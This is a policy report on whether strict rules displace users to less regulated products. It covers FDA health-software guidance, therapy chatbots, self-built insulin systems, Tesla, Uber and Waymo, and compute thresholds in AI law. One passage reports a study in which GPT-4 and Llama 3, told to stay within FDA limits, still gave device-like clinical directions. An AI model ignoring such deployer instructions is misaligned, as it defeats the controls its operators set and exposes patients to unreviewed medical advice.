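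A product fails the low-risk test if it pierces the skin, sits inside the body, or uses a technology that may endanger people without specific controls. The FDA gives lasers and radiation as examples of such technology. A chatbot that mishandles a suicidal user might also fail the test for that last reason, but none of the nine worked examples in the guidance is a chatbot.

The second exemption is for clinical decision support, meaning software that helps health professionals decide what to do. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a function has to meet four conditions to escape the device rules:

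1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and body sensors.
2. It works from medical information such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not direct it.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't mainly rely on the software.

A program that takes a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation from a report and gives a doctor a ranked list of treatments can meet the third condition, but one that finds the arrhythmia in the heart trace fails the first. The fourth condition excludes software used in emergencies, because a doctor has no time to check its reasoning. Software that makes recommendations to patients counts as a device, although another policy, such as the one on wellness, may exempt it from enforcement.

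### What the FDA changed in 2026

The FDA revised both documents on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment, and reissued the one on decision support later that month. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) compared the old and new texts in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a post on a law firm's blog, and found that both revisions moved towards less oversight.

The wellness policy changed more. The FDA had earlier warned WHOOP, which makes a fitness wearable, that estimating blood pressure was inherently diagnostic. Under the new policy, a wearable may estimate blood pressure or even blood glucose without review if the method is non-invasive, the values are validated and the purpose is only wellness. The product must not name a disease or guide treatment.

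The FDA's 2022 guidance on decision support treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device. The agency now says it will not enforce the device rules against such software where only one option is clinically appropriate. For example, software may estimate a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble from smoking, weight and blood results, but a program that predicts an event in the next 24 hours remains under oversight. Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency hasn't changed its reading of the statute on this point. It has only chosen not to enforce it, and could reverse that choice without going to Congress.

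These changes expanded the less regulated category without any developer moving a product into it, so they aren't evidence that strict rules drove products out of device regulation. The commissioner, Marty Makary, presented them as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation.

Gonzalez and Newberger describe something closer to the critics' argument. In their experience, when small, cautious companies asked the FDA about products much like those of the large technology firms, the agency told them their products were devices, while the large firms kept selling theirs. This account comes from lawyers who advise such companies, but it fits the selection problem, in which a rule burdens careful makers most.

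### Woebot

Woebot, a chatbot launched in 2017, guided people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. According to *Woebot*, a case note from Harvard's D3, every message it sent came from a bank that designers and mental health experts had approved, and it used AI mainly to interpret what users wrote.

The evidence for Woebot was good for an app but thin for a medical treatment. In *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) randomly assigned 70 people aged 18 to 28 to two weeks of Woebot or a self-help text. Depressive symptoms fell more in the Woebot group, a moderate effect of 0.44 standard deviations. But the trial was short and unblinded, and Darcy was Woebot's founder. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* reviews a later trial that found four weeks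 of Woebot no worse than clinician-led group therapy.

In 2021 the FDA gave its breakthrough designation to WB001, a version of Woebot for postpartum depression. The designation offers a developer faster and closer review, but not permission to sell. The Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study* records that the FDA had not evaluated, cleared or approved the apps Woebot Health actually offered. The company had raised $123 million by the time the app closed, according to Refractor's *Therapy shock*.

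Woebot closed on 30 June 2025. In an interview summarised in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025), Darcy gave two reasons. One was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation. The other was the arrival of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. In July 2023 Woebot had announced research on adding them, but the FDA had not told developers how to test products built on them. Nine people stayed on to build something new that would avoid the FDA.

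This is direct evidence for the first premise, and one of the few documented cases of a team planning to move from a regulated form of product to an unregulated one. However, the FDA never ordered Woebot off the market. The public app had run for eight years without authorisation and could presumably have gone on. The company couldn't afford to bring out the medical version, whose medical claims might have brought in revenue. Large language models would also have made a scripted chatbot look dated under any rules. So regulation, a weak business and stronger competition are all plausible explanations for the closure.

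Not every closure in this market had to do with regulation. Yara, another AI therapy start-up, ran out of money in July 2025. Its founder told Fortune (2025) that he had been reluctant to seek more because he doubted that language models were safe enough for therapy.

While Woebot was winding down, people were already using ChatGPT and Claude for emotional support and as a kind of life coach. OpenAI and Anthropic had not needed FDA clearance to release them.

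The uncertainty that Darcy described has begun to ease. In November 2025 an FDA advisory committee considered what evidence it would want for a hypothetical prescription chatbot to treat major depression, according to Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025). A month later the FDA cleared diabetes software by UpDoc, which the company calls the first cleared software device in which patients interact with a large language model. Patients report their data by voice or chat and receive new instructions under a plan their clinician has set, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*. This task is far narrower than therapy, but the FDA cleared the software through the ordinary 510(k) route.

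### Illinois and the complaint from Ash

Illinois regulates the service instead of the device. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, bars companies from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000. The act exempts self-help material that is not presented as therapy.

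The exemption partly supports Slingshot's complaint that the law restricted apps like Ash but not general chatbots, because a company that never mentions therapy can more plausibly claim the exemption than one that sells emotional support. But Slingshot also called Ash a wellbeing product, so it might have tried the same defence instead of choosing to leave.

General chatbots still face other legal pressure. Law360 reported that the Texas attorney general opened an investigation in August 2025 into the marketing of chatbots as mental health tools.

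### General chatbots that act like devices

The exemption for decision support depends on makers being able to keep their software within the four conditions. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested whether GPT-4 and Llama 3 could do so in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024; revised version in npj Digital Medicine, 2025). They instructed the models to stay within the FDA's criteria for unregulated software, then posed clinical scenarios ranging from preventive care to emergencies. Despite the instructions, both models readily produced output that would make software a device, across a range of scenarios.

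This is good evidence for the second premise, since a general model will do the work of a regulated product even when told not to. The researchers assessed whether the output looked like a device's, not whether the advice was harmful. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

OpenAI came closer to offering a regulated device in January 2026 with ChatGPT Health, which can use a person's own medical records to explain test results and help them prepare for appointments. OpenAI says the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Anthropic makes a similar statement about its own health product, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital*.

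Two students, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) that ChatGPT Health is a medical device despite its disclaimer. They reason that the FDA may infer intended use from any relevant source, including a product's design and what the maker knows about its customers. OpenAI, they say, knows that people ask ChatGPT about their health, and some will use ChatGPT Health to avoid paying for a doctor. In their view, if the company does not build in safeguards against that, the omission is a design choice that makes diagnosis part of the intended use, and one device function is enough to bring a product under FDA regulation.

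The first steps of Martin and Peile's argument are sound, and the FDA's position on software that advises patients supports them. The argument is weaker where it infers intent from missing safeguards. Taken literally, that inference would make a search engine a device, because its owner also knows that people look up their symptoms and does not stop them. Their case is stronger for a product that has "Health" in its name and invites people to upload their records than it would be for ordinary ChatGPT.

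Free the People, a group that advocates lighter rules, argues in *Health AI Exposes Regulatory Rot at the FDA* that general chatbots escaped FDA regulation because their makers did not intend them for healthcare, and that improving them for diagnosis would now be a legal risk. If so, the rule rewards companies for leaving a popular health tool slightly worse than it could be. The argument is plausible, though OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health despite that risk.

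### Insulin systems that patients built

People with type 1 diabetes provided a clearer example of users deliberately leaving regulated products. In the mid-2010s, a group of them grew tired of waiting for manufacturers to sell a system that adjusts insulin automatically, so they wrote their own software and shared it online under the slogan "We are not waiting". The software reads a glucose sensor and changes the dose from an insulin pump every few minutes. OpenAPS came first, followed by Loop and AndroidAPS. Because users assembled the system themselves, no company was selling a device for the FDA to review.

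In 2019 the FDA warned against unauthorised diabetes systems after a patient who used one suffered an insulin overdose. But the best evidence on the software itself is favourable. A randomised trial by Burnside and colleagues, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2022, assigned 97 people to either an open-source system or a sensor and pump without automatic dosing. After 24 weeks, the open-source group was spending 14 percentage points more of the day in the target glucose range, or more than three extra hours. The researchers supplied the equipment and training, so people who build a system alone at home may do worse.

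Tidepool, a non-profit organisation, later turned Loop into a product, which the FDA cleared in January 2023, partly based on data from people who had been using the home-built version.

Approval delays evidently pushed these users outside the rules, since they said so at the time. The rule still doesn't look self-defeating, because nobody has shown that the unapproved versions were more dangerous than devices sold without any rule would have been. The gap also narrowed, although it took years. This was possible because these users, unusually, had technical skills and daily measurements that showed at once whether a change had gone wrong. People who confide in a chatbot have no such measurements.

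### Would people have used chatbots anyway?

The third premise holds here only if device rules sent people to general chatbots, and both timing and scale are evidence against this. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, more than two and a half years before Woebot closed, and people took it up for emotional support while Woebot was still running. Woebot had hosted more than two million conversations since its launch, by Refractor's count. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, it said that more than 230 million people were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. The first figure counts conversations and the second counts people, but Woebot's total is still under 1% of ChatGPT's weekly number. Former users of Ash mostly chose general chatbots for instant access and low cost, neither of which depends on device law.

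A stronger version of the critics' claim is that strict rules may have mattered more by preventing products than by closing them. Without the FDA's requirements, Woebot might have added a language model in 2023, and other companies might have built careful health chatbots. This is plausible because Rogers found that easing the rules on established devices brought in new firms. Some of the people who now ask ChatGPT would then be using a chatbot designed by clinicians, though they would probably be using a chatbot either way.

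Researchers could estimate the effect in Illinois by measuring how the share of people using general chatbots for emotional support changed after the August 2025 law, and comparing that with the change in neighbouring states. If the share rose from 20% to 30% in Illinois and from 20% to 28% next door (the figures are invented), the law would account for about two percentage points. The true effect may be too small for a survey to detect, because few people used apps like Ash in the first place. Such a study would measure only the movement of users, and researchers would also have to compare what happened to those users to assess harm.

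Some companies say device rules contributed to the withdrawal of their specialised products from the market. There is only weak evidence so far that these rules caused the widespread use of general chatbots for health.

### Wider scope or lighter rules

Even if displacement is real, a regulator could extend the rule to the substitute instead of loosening it. Martin and Peile want this for ChatGPT Health, and it would address Slingshot's complaint as directly as a repeal would. In the invented example, there are 4 injuries per million uses under the rule and 12 outside it, so the average is 8 when half of all use moves outside. If the regulator then covers half of that outside use, and those products become as safe as the approved ones, the average falls to 6.

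The calculation assumes that the newly covered products can meet the standard and stay on the market. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, objects that treating mental health chatbots as devices would also cover useful wellness apps that are not medical in any ordinary sense. If those apps closed, their users might end up with nothing. About a quarter of the former Ash users who answered the survey said this had happened to them.

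Generative chatbots are also harder to test than scripted ones, which a regulator can test by reading the script. In a paper for its advisory committee, the FDA describes generative products as giving "unbounded outputs", which no set of tests can cover completely. UpDoc passed review with a narrow task and a clinician's plan to follow, both of which a general chatbot lacks.

The scope of the wider rule matters most. If the FDA required clearance for ChatGPT Health alone, OpenAI could withdraw it, and users could paste the same test results into ordinary ChatGPT. They would lose any protections the health version had, and the rule would have repeated the problem it was meant to solve. To prevent this, the rule would have to depend on what a chatbot does when asked a medical question, whatever its maker calls it. It would then cover nearly every general chatbot. A full device review for each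 seems unrealistic, but a regulator could require less, such as tests of how a chatbot responds to a suicidal user and reports of serious incidents.

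## Driver assistance, self-driving cars and the line between their rules

Medical device law sorts health software by its intended use. California sorts driving software by whether a person has to watch the road, which also depends partly on how the maker describes its product. Since 2016, three companies have argued that their cars needed no permit for self-driving vehicles because a person still had to watch the road. Their cases bear mainly on the second premise, that a less regulated form serves the same need. Vehicles also have data on injuries per mile, which bears on the third premise, about harm. No comparable data exists for chatbots.

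### The levels of automation

SAE International, which sets engineering standards for the motor industry, grades driving automation from 0 to 5.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in briefly | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and stays responsible |
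| 3 | Drives in set conditions | May look away, but must take over when asked |
| 4 | Drives in set areas or conditions, with no need of rescue | Nothing, within those limits |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Nothing |

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), usually called FSD, is at Level 2, while the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox operate at Level 4, according to Gizmodo's *California Regulator Says Tesla’s ‘Robotaxis’ Are More Like a Limo*. The levels don't rank capability, so a Level 2 system may handle city junctions while a Level 3 system may work only in slow motorway traffic. Under SAE's approach, the maker assigns the level according to how it designed the feature, so a company can keep a very capable system at Level 2 by requiring the driver to supervise it.

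The person at the wheel of a Level 2 car is legally the driver. From Level 3 upwards the system drives while it is switched on, so California's rules for autonomous vehicles start there. This division assumes that people at Level 2 pay attention. In September 2026 a US congressman asked the federal safety regulator whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, after people had filmed 43 Tesla drivers asleep (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*).

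### Self-certification and type approval

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes for parts such as mirrors. The agency checks compliance afterwards and can order a recall if it finds a dangerous defect. It has come to rely on recalls more than on new standards.

In September 2016, NHTSA (2016) issued guidance on how its recall authority applies to driving software. The agency can order a recall even if no federal standard covers the technology. It counts software as vehicle equipment, including software that owners add later. If engineers know why a program is dangerous, the agency can treat the fault as a defect before anyone has crashed.

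In the European Union, an authority must approve a vehicle before anyone can sell it. The Dutch authority, RDW, issues about 50,000 of these type approvals a year for vehicles and their components. A driver assistance system counts as a component, so even a Level 2 system needs approval in advance. In the United States, the same system would face only post-market oversight and liability at the federal level. States add their own rules for autonomous vehicles, which differ widely from state to state.

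### The comma.ai letter

George Hotz founded comma.ai to sell a driver assistance kit, the $999 comma one, which improved the lane-keeping and cruise control of certain Hondas and Acuras. In January 2016 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) sent him a cease-and-desist letter. Hotz replied that the state's requirements didn't apply because the driver had to monitor the car constantly, according to Fortune's *This Self-Driving Car Startup Just Shelved Its Device* (2016).

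NHTSA wrote to him on 27 October 2016. It "strongly encouraged" him to delay selling the device until he could ensure it was safe, and it enclosed fifteen questions, which Tatarevic (2016) went through one by one in *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel*:

- Three asked how owners install the device, what its features are and how a driver uses it.
- Three asked where and when it could operate safely, what testing supported that answer, and what comma.ai was doing to keep drivers safe.
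- Three asked which cars it supported, whether installing it had side effects on the car, and what it would do in an unsupported one.
- Three asked about federal standards, two of them about the mirror.
- The rest asked for the dates of sale and shipping and for any other evidence of safety.

Hotz had to answer by 10 November or risk a fine of $21,000 a day. His answers had to be under oath (Eno Center for Transportation, *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation*, 2016). NHTSA warned that it could prohibit sales if it found the device defective, but it did not ban the device or tell Hotz to cancel it.

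Hotz cancelled it the next day. He wrote on Twitter that he would rather build technology than deal with regulators and lawyers, and that the company would look at other products and markets.

Observers disagreed about how heavy the demand was. Tatarevic thought comma.ai could have answered in a day, and Jalopnik's *The Feds Were Right To Question The Safety* called the questions reasonable and an invitation to a dialogue. But Robohub's *comma ai cancels comma one add on box after threats from nhtsa* argued that Tesla could answer many questions that comma.ai couldn't, because a tiny start-up can't test as extensively and comma.ai's system relied entirely on machine learning. The threat of fines was not unusual. In its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, NHTSA (2021) set the maximum fine at $22,992 a day for one set of questions, and NHTSA (2023) set it at $26,315 a day for another.

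The letter evidently triggered the cancellation, but there may have been other reasons. The comma one replaced the rear-view mirror, which federal rules require, and the Eno Center for Transportation called this a fatal flaw. The Truth About Cars' *Hotz Cancels Comma One Autonomous Driving Device After NHTSA Information Request* (2016) suggested that Hotz might have been using the letter as an excuse to drop a product that was far from complete.

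About a month later, comma.ai released its driving software, openpilot, as open source, so owners could install it themselves. It has more than 10,000 active users by the company's count and works on over 325 car models. Its users have driven more than 100 million miles, 56% of them with the software engaged.

This is displacement in the strict sense, since the same team offered the same function without selling a finished driving product. Giving the code away ended the planned launch that NHTSA had asked about, but it didn't clearly take the software beyond the agency's reach, because NHTSA's 2016 guidance covers aftermarket software. The case supports the first premise, though it is surprising that a request for information was enough to stop a small firm's launch. It offers little evidence on the third premise, because mileage without a crash count can't show whether openpilot is more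 dangerous than the comma one would have been, and openpilot's user base is under 1% the size of Tesla's.

### Tesla's ride service in California

A company that wants to run driverless taxis in California needs permits from the DMV and from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services. Operators send the CPUC data on each trip, including location, miles travelled, idling time and any time a car is stuck for more than two minutes. The DMV says its testing reports leave out any system below Level 3.

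Tesla runs a paid ride service called Robotaxi in the San Francisco Bay Area. Electrek's *California regulator confirms Tesla is ‘not operating an autonomous vehicle service’* reports that Pat Tsen, a senior official at the California Public Utilities Commission, confirmed in March 2026 that the state does not classify it as an autonomous vehicle service. Tesla uses a Level 2 system and holds a charter-party carrier permit, the type limousine companies get. The person at the wheel counts as an ordinary driver, and Tesla doesn't have to file the reports that Waymo and Zoox must file.

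Tsen's reasoning is defensible, because if the employee really is driving, the ride resembles one in any taxi with driver assistance. The classification becomes a problem if the name leads passengers or drivers to expect more of the software than it can do.

On 16 December 2025 the California DMV ruled that "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", Tesla's names for the versions it sells to car owners, were misleading and broke state law (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla's advertising had included a claim that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". A judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. Tesla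 had already added "(Supervised)" to the other name. According to Gizmodo, Tesla at first accepted the ruling but later sued to reverse it.

Technical limits probably explain why Tesla has a person at the wheel better than California's permit line does. According to Electrek, Tesla told the CPUC in February 2026 that its service relied on human drivers in the car and on remote operators in both the Bay Area and Austin. Texas has some of the lightest rules in the country, so a company that kept a driver only to avoid California's paperwork could have dropped the driver there. The permit line does explain why the public knows so little about the service. Tesla files no trip data, while Waymo publishes its crash record, although both sell rides in the same area as robotaxis or under a similar name.

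### Uber's move to Arizona

Uber made the same argument about supervision in December 2016, when it began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a testing permit. An Uber employee sat at the wheel, and the company said the law didn't apply to cars that needed constant monitoring. The DMV disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars a week after the launch. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which required no such permit and whose governor publicly welcomed them.

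The California permit cost $150, and about twenty companies already had one, so the fee can't have been the obstacle. Permit holders also had to report crashes and each time a human took over from the software. Uber may have wanted to avoid reporting this, or it may have refused to concede that its cars needed a permit. It obtained a California permit the following March and went on testing in both states.

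On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a Volvo, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In November 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal transport accident investigator, found that the car's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. When the software detected the danger, it delayed braking for a second, which Uber had built in to prevent false alarms. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

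The operator was watching a television programme on a phone. Uber had by then cut its crews from two people to one. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, including weak supervision of its operators, as a contributing factor and faulted Arizona for insufficient oversight of testing. It recommended that Arizona require companies to apply before testing, with a plan for managing the risk of inattentive operators.

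Critics and defenders of strict rules can both cite this case. A permit rule pushed cars into a state with less oversight, and one of Uber's cars later killed someone there. But Arizona had the weak rule, and the NTSB's remedy was more approval. California's permit probably would not have prevented the death either, since Uber held one at the time and the state's application didn't involve a test of how the software recognised pedestrians. The crash followed the permit dispute, but the causes that the NTSB identified were mostly Uber's own decisions.

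### Waymo's growth and crash record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, did apply for the permits. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, 55% of them in Los Angeles and the Bay Area, according to Waymo's own safety data. In September 2026 its robotaxi service was open to the public in 14 cities, as Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*.

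From July to September 2026, Waymo gave 4.08 million rides in California and drove 33.3 million miles there, nearly double the distance of a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In August the CPUC approved a service area covering 18 counties. Permits may even have helped Waymo grow by giving riders a reason to trust the cars.

California's permits probably also caused some delay. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public around Phoenix in 2020, but the CPUC didn't let it charge for driverless rides across San Francisco until August 2023. San Francisco's streets are harder to drive on than Phoenix's suburbs, so the three-year gap is at best an upper limit on the delay from permits.

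Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo, no driver | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The last row corresponds to about 3 serious crashes over 271 million miles, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had. The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

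Waymo produced these figures itself, but it bases them on crashes it must report to NHTSA and publishes the data for others to check. The injury comparison slightly favors Waymo because nearly half of its recent miles in California had nobody aboard, and an empty car has no occupant to injure. But the fall in airbag deployments, which depend much less on who is inside, is just as large.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, found a smaller but still substantial advantage. Its article *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same places. Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower overall. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the data covered few miles.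 For the study behind these figures, *Rise of the machines*, researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Their judgement affects the result, since they counted only 22% of the crashes involving Level 4 vehicles as reportable or possibly reportable.

Neither comparison shows whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than average drivers. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would have had about three fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has covered, too few for a firm estimate. Waymo's cars also drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) noted, so their record may not carry over to other places.

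### Why Level 2 figures are hard to compare

Tesla counted 1.48 million active FSD users in the second quarter of 2026, and owners had driven 13 billion miles with FSD by August, according to *Tesla FSD Hits 13 Billion Miles as User Base Reaches 1.5 Million* (2026), a post on the blog of Basenor, which sells Tesla accessories. Those miles are nearly fifty times the distance Waymo's cars have driven with nobody at the wheel. The third premise would have real force here if supervised driving were more dangerous than the driverless kind, but the available figures can't show whether it is.

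A crash rate for a Level 2 car measures the software and the driver together. The driver may prevent a crash that the software was about to cause, or may grow inattentive after months without a problem and cause one. At Level 4, every crash counts toward the system's record.

Drivers also choose when to switch a Level 2 system on. Suppose that a system has no effect on safety, that cars crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million miles in cities, and that owners drive 10 million miles on each. If they use the system for 8 million of the motorway miles and 2 million of the city miles, it will record 16 crashes in 10 million miles. The other 10 million miles will produce 34. The system would appear to halve the crash rate while doing nothing at all. (These figures are invented.)

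The definition of a crash matters just as much. The CPUC counts any contact, however slight, so Waymo had 201 collisions in California from July to September 2026, or 6.0 per million miles. That is about nine times the rate of injury crashes in Waymo's own data for the same kind of driving. Comparing the CPUC rate with a Level 2 rate that counted only airbag deployments would make Waymo look dangerous.

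The best official figure for Tesla's system comes from the Netherlands and has most of these problems. By mid-2026, nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million kilometres (15 million miles) there without any "relevant incidents", according to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. RDW doesn't define the term or make clear whether the software was switched on for the whole distance. At the human benchmark that Waymo uses, drivers would have about three serious crashes over that distance. Dutch roads are safer than American city streets, so ordinary drivers might well have had none.

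For Level 2 cars, nobody has published a rate of harm that allows for road type and driver.

### Europe's decisions on supervised driving

Tesla had to satisfy regulators before it could launch FSD in Europe. The Dutch regulator RDW examined the software for more than eighteen months and approved it for the Netherlands in April 2026. Its staff carried out more than 1,000 test runs on tracks and public roads, and checked Tesla's data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving. RDW also requires Tesla to report every month instead of every year. The software differs from the American version, so crash figures for one don't apply to the other.

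According to Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), Tesla used a procedure for new technology that requires the applicant to show that a system is at least as safe as the current requirements demand. RDW first said that FSD was safer than other driver assistance systems, but in its later explanation said only that it was at least as safe. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, objects that no public evidence supports even the claim of a benefit. In a letter to ministers, it urged countries not to recognise the approval until someone other than Tesla had publicly answered its questions.

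Other countries can accept the Dutch approval without testing the system themselves, as The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD* explains. Nearly a dozen had done so by late November 2026, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). EU-wide approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65% of the EU's population. Germany's transport minister supports it, as Stan (2026) reported in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*. The deciding committee has postponed its meeting to 15 December and may vote then.

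The product has changed in the meantime. In November RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the margin by which the software can exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%, which lowers its top speed on a 50 km/h road from 75 to 55 km/h (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Tesla has also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving (ETSC, 2026, *Q&A*), and the European Commission wants further safety changes before any EU-wide approval (Jakobi, 2026, *Tesla Assisted Driving*). Tesla asked for the speed change itself, but it was seeking votes at the time, so the prospect of refusal is the most likely reason.

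Needing approval also gives a company a reason to pressure its examiner. Carmakers in Europe pay for these reviews. Emails obtained by Reuters show that Tesla disputed a €365,000 bill from RDW, the Dutch regulator, for five months of work and withheld payment pending an hourly breakdown (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*). A week after the complaint, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the agency could reduce its work, and RDW later offered to watch some tests remotely. The bill was tiny for Tesla but might have been prohibitive for a firm like comma.ai.

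Comparison with Europe also helps separate the effect of the rules from other reasons for staying at Level 2. Supervised systems need approval there, so Tesla gains no exemption by requiring a driver, but it still offers the same kind of product as in California and Texas. The commercial reasons for doing so are strong everywhere. A company can sell a supervised system to anyone with a suitable car, because the owner handles whatever the software can't, while Waymo has to map each city and run its own fleet. Tesla's marketing also gives its system the appeal of self-driving without the engineering that Level 4 requires.

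California could narrow its reporting gap by extending the quarterly reports to ride services that use Level 2 systems, without requiring Tesla to get a driverless permit. The CPUC has opened a rulemaking on autonomous ride services, in which Waymo asked for broader transparency rules and Tesla called reports on Level 2 services "burdensome", according to Electrek. Each company is arguing for the rule that suits it, but the reports would supply some of the mileage figures needed for a fair comparison.

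## Rules on general-purpose AI models and what they leave out

General-purpose AI models can do many tasks and aren't built for one regulated use, so rules can't classify them by intended use or by whether a driver is present. The model behind a coding tool may also answer questions about chest pain. Legislators have therefore based rules on whether a developer has released the model, how much computing went into training it, how large the company is, and whether anyone can download the model's weights, which are its trained parameters.

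The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both draw lines of this kind. Neither requires pre-market approval, so the first premise, that approval makes the regulated form slower and more expensive, is weaker here than it was for medical devices.

### Where the European and Californian lines run

The AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. Providers that put such a model on the EU market must document it, give information about it to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. As a rough guide, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate text, images or video and took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic calculations) to train.

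The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also assess and reduce serious risks, test the model by attacking it, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can put a model below this threshold in the same class if it judges the model equally capable.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules only since 2 August 2026, when it gained powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent providers the first formal requests on 24 August. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents,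 Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. Their developers must publish a report with each release and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

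| Line | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Duties attach to models on the EU market | Reports on release, plus some duties on internal use |
| Training compute | Full duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Nothing below 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Developer size | No general exemption | Full duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Open weights | Less paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk | No exemption |
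| Foreign developers | Covered if they sell or release in the EU | No exemption |

### What falls outside each line

The European duties largely do not apply to a developer that keeps a model for its own staff and sells nothing that depends on it. California partly closes this gap by requiring large developers to send summaries to the state of the catastrophic risks they find in internal use.

Developers sometimes hold strong models back. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company gave its Mythos 5 model only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. It gave the public Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it restricted Mythos 5 because attackers could misuse it, so the case is not evidence that a legal rule changed the company's plans.

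The compute thresholds leave out smaller models, which improve quickly. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year. A capability found only in models above the threshold this year may therefore appear in models below it next year.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them at a time, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of one), which comes to about 6.2 × 10¹¹ operations per token for K3. At that rate, K3 would cross the European line after about 16 trillion tokens and the Californian one after about 160 trillion.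 Moonshot reported training the previous generation, K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens, so K3 may well be above the European line and below the Californian one. This estimate leaves out the operations added by later stages of training.

There is no well-documented case of a developer shrinking a model to stay under a threshold, and the incentive looks weak. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, far more than the paperwork. Even if many models clustered just below 10²⁶ FLOP, it would be hard to tell why, since developers also cut training compute to save money or because they have found better methods.

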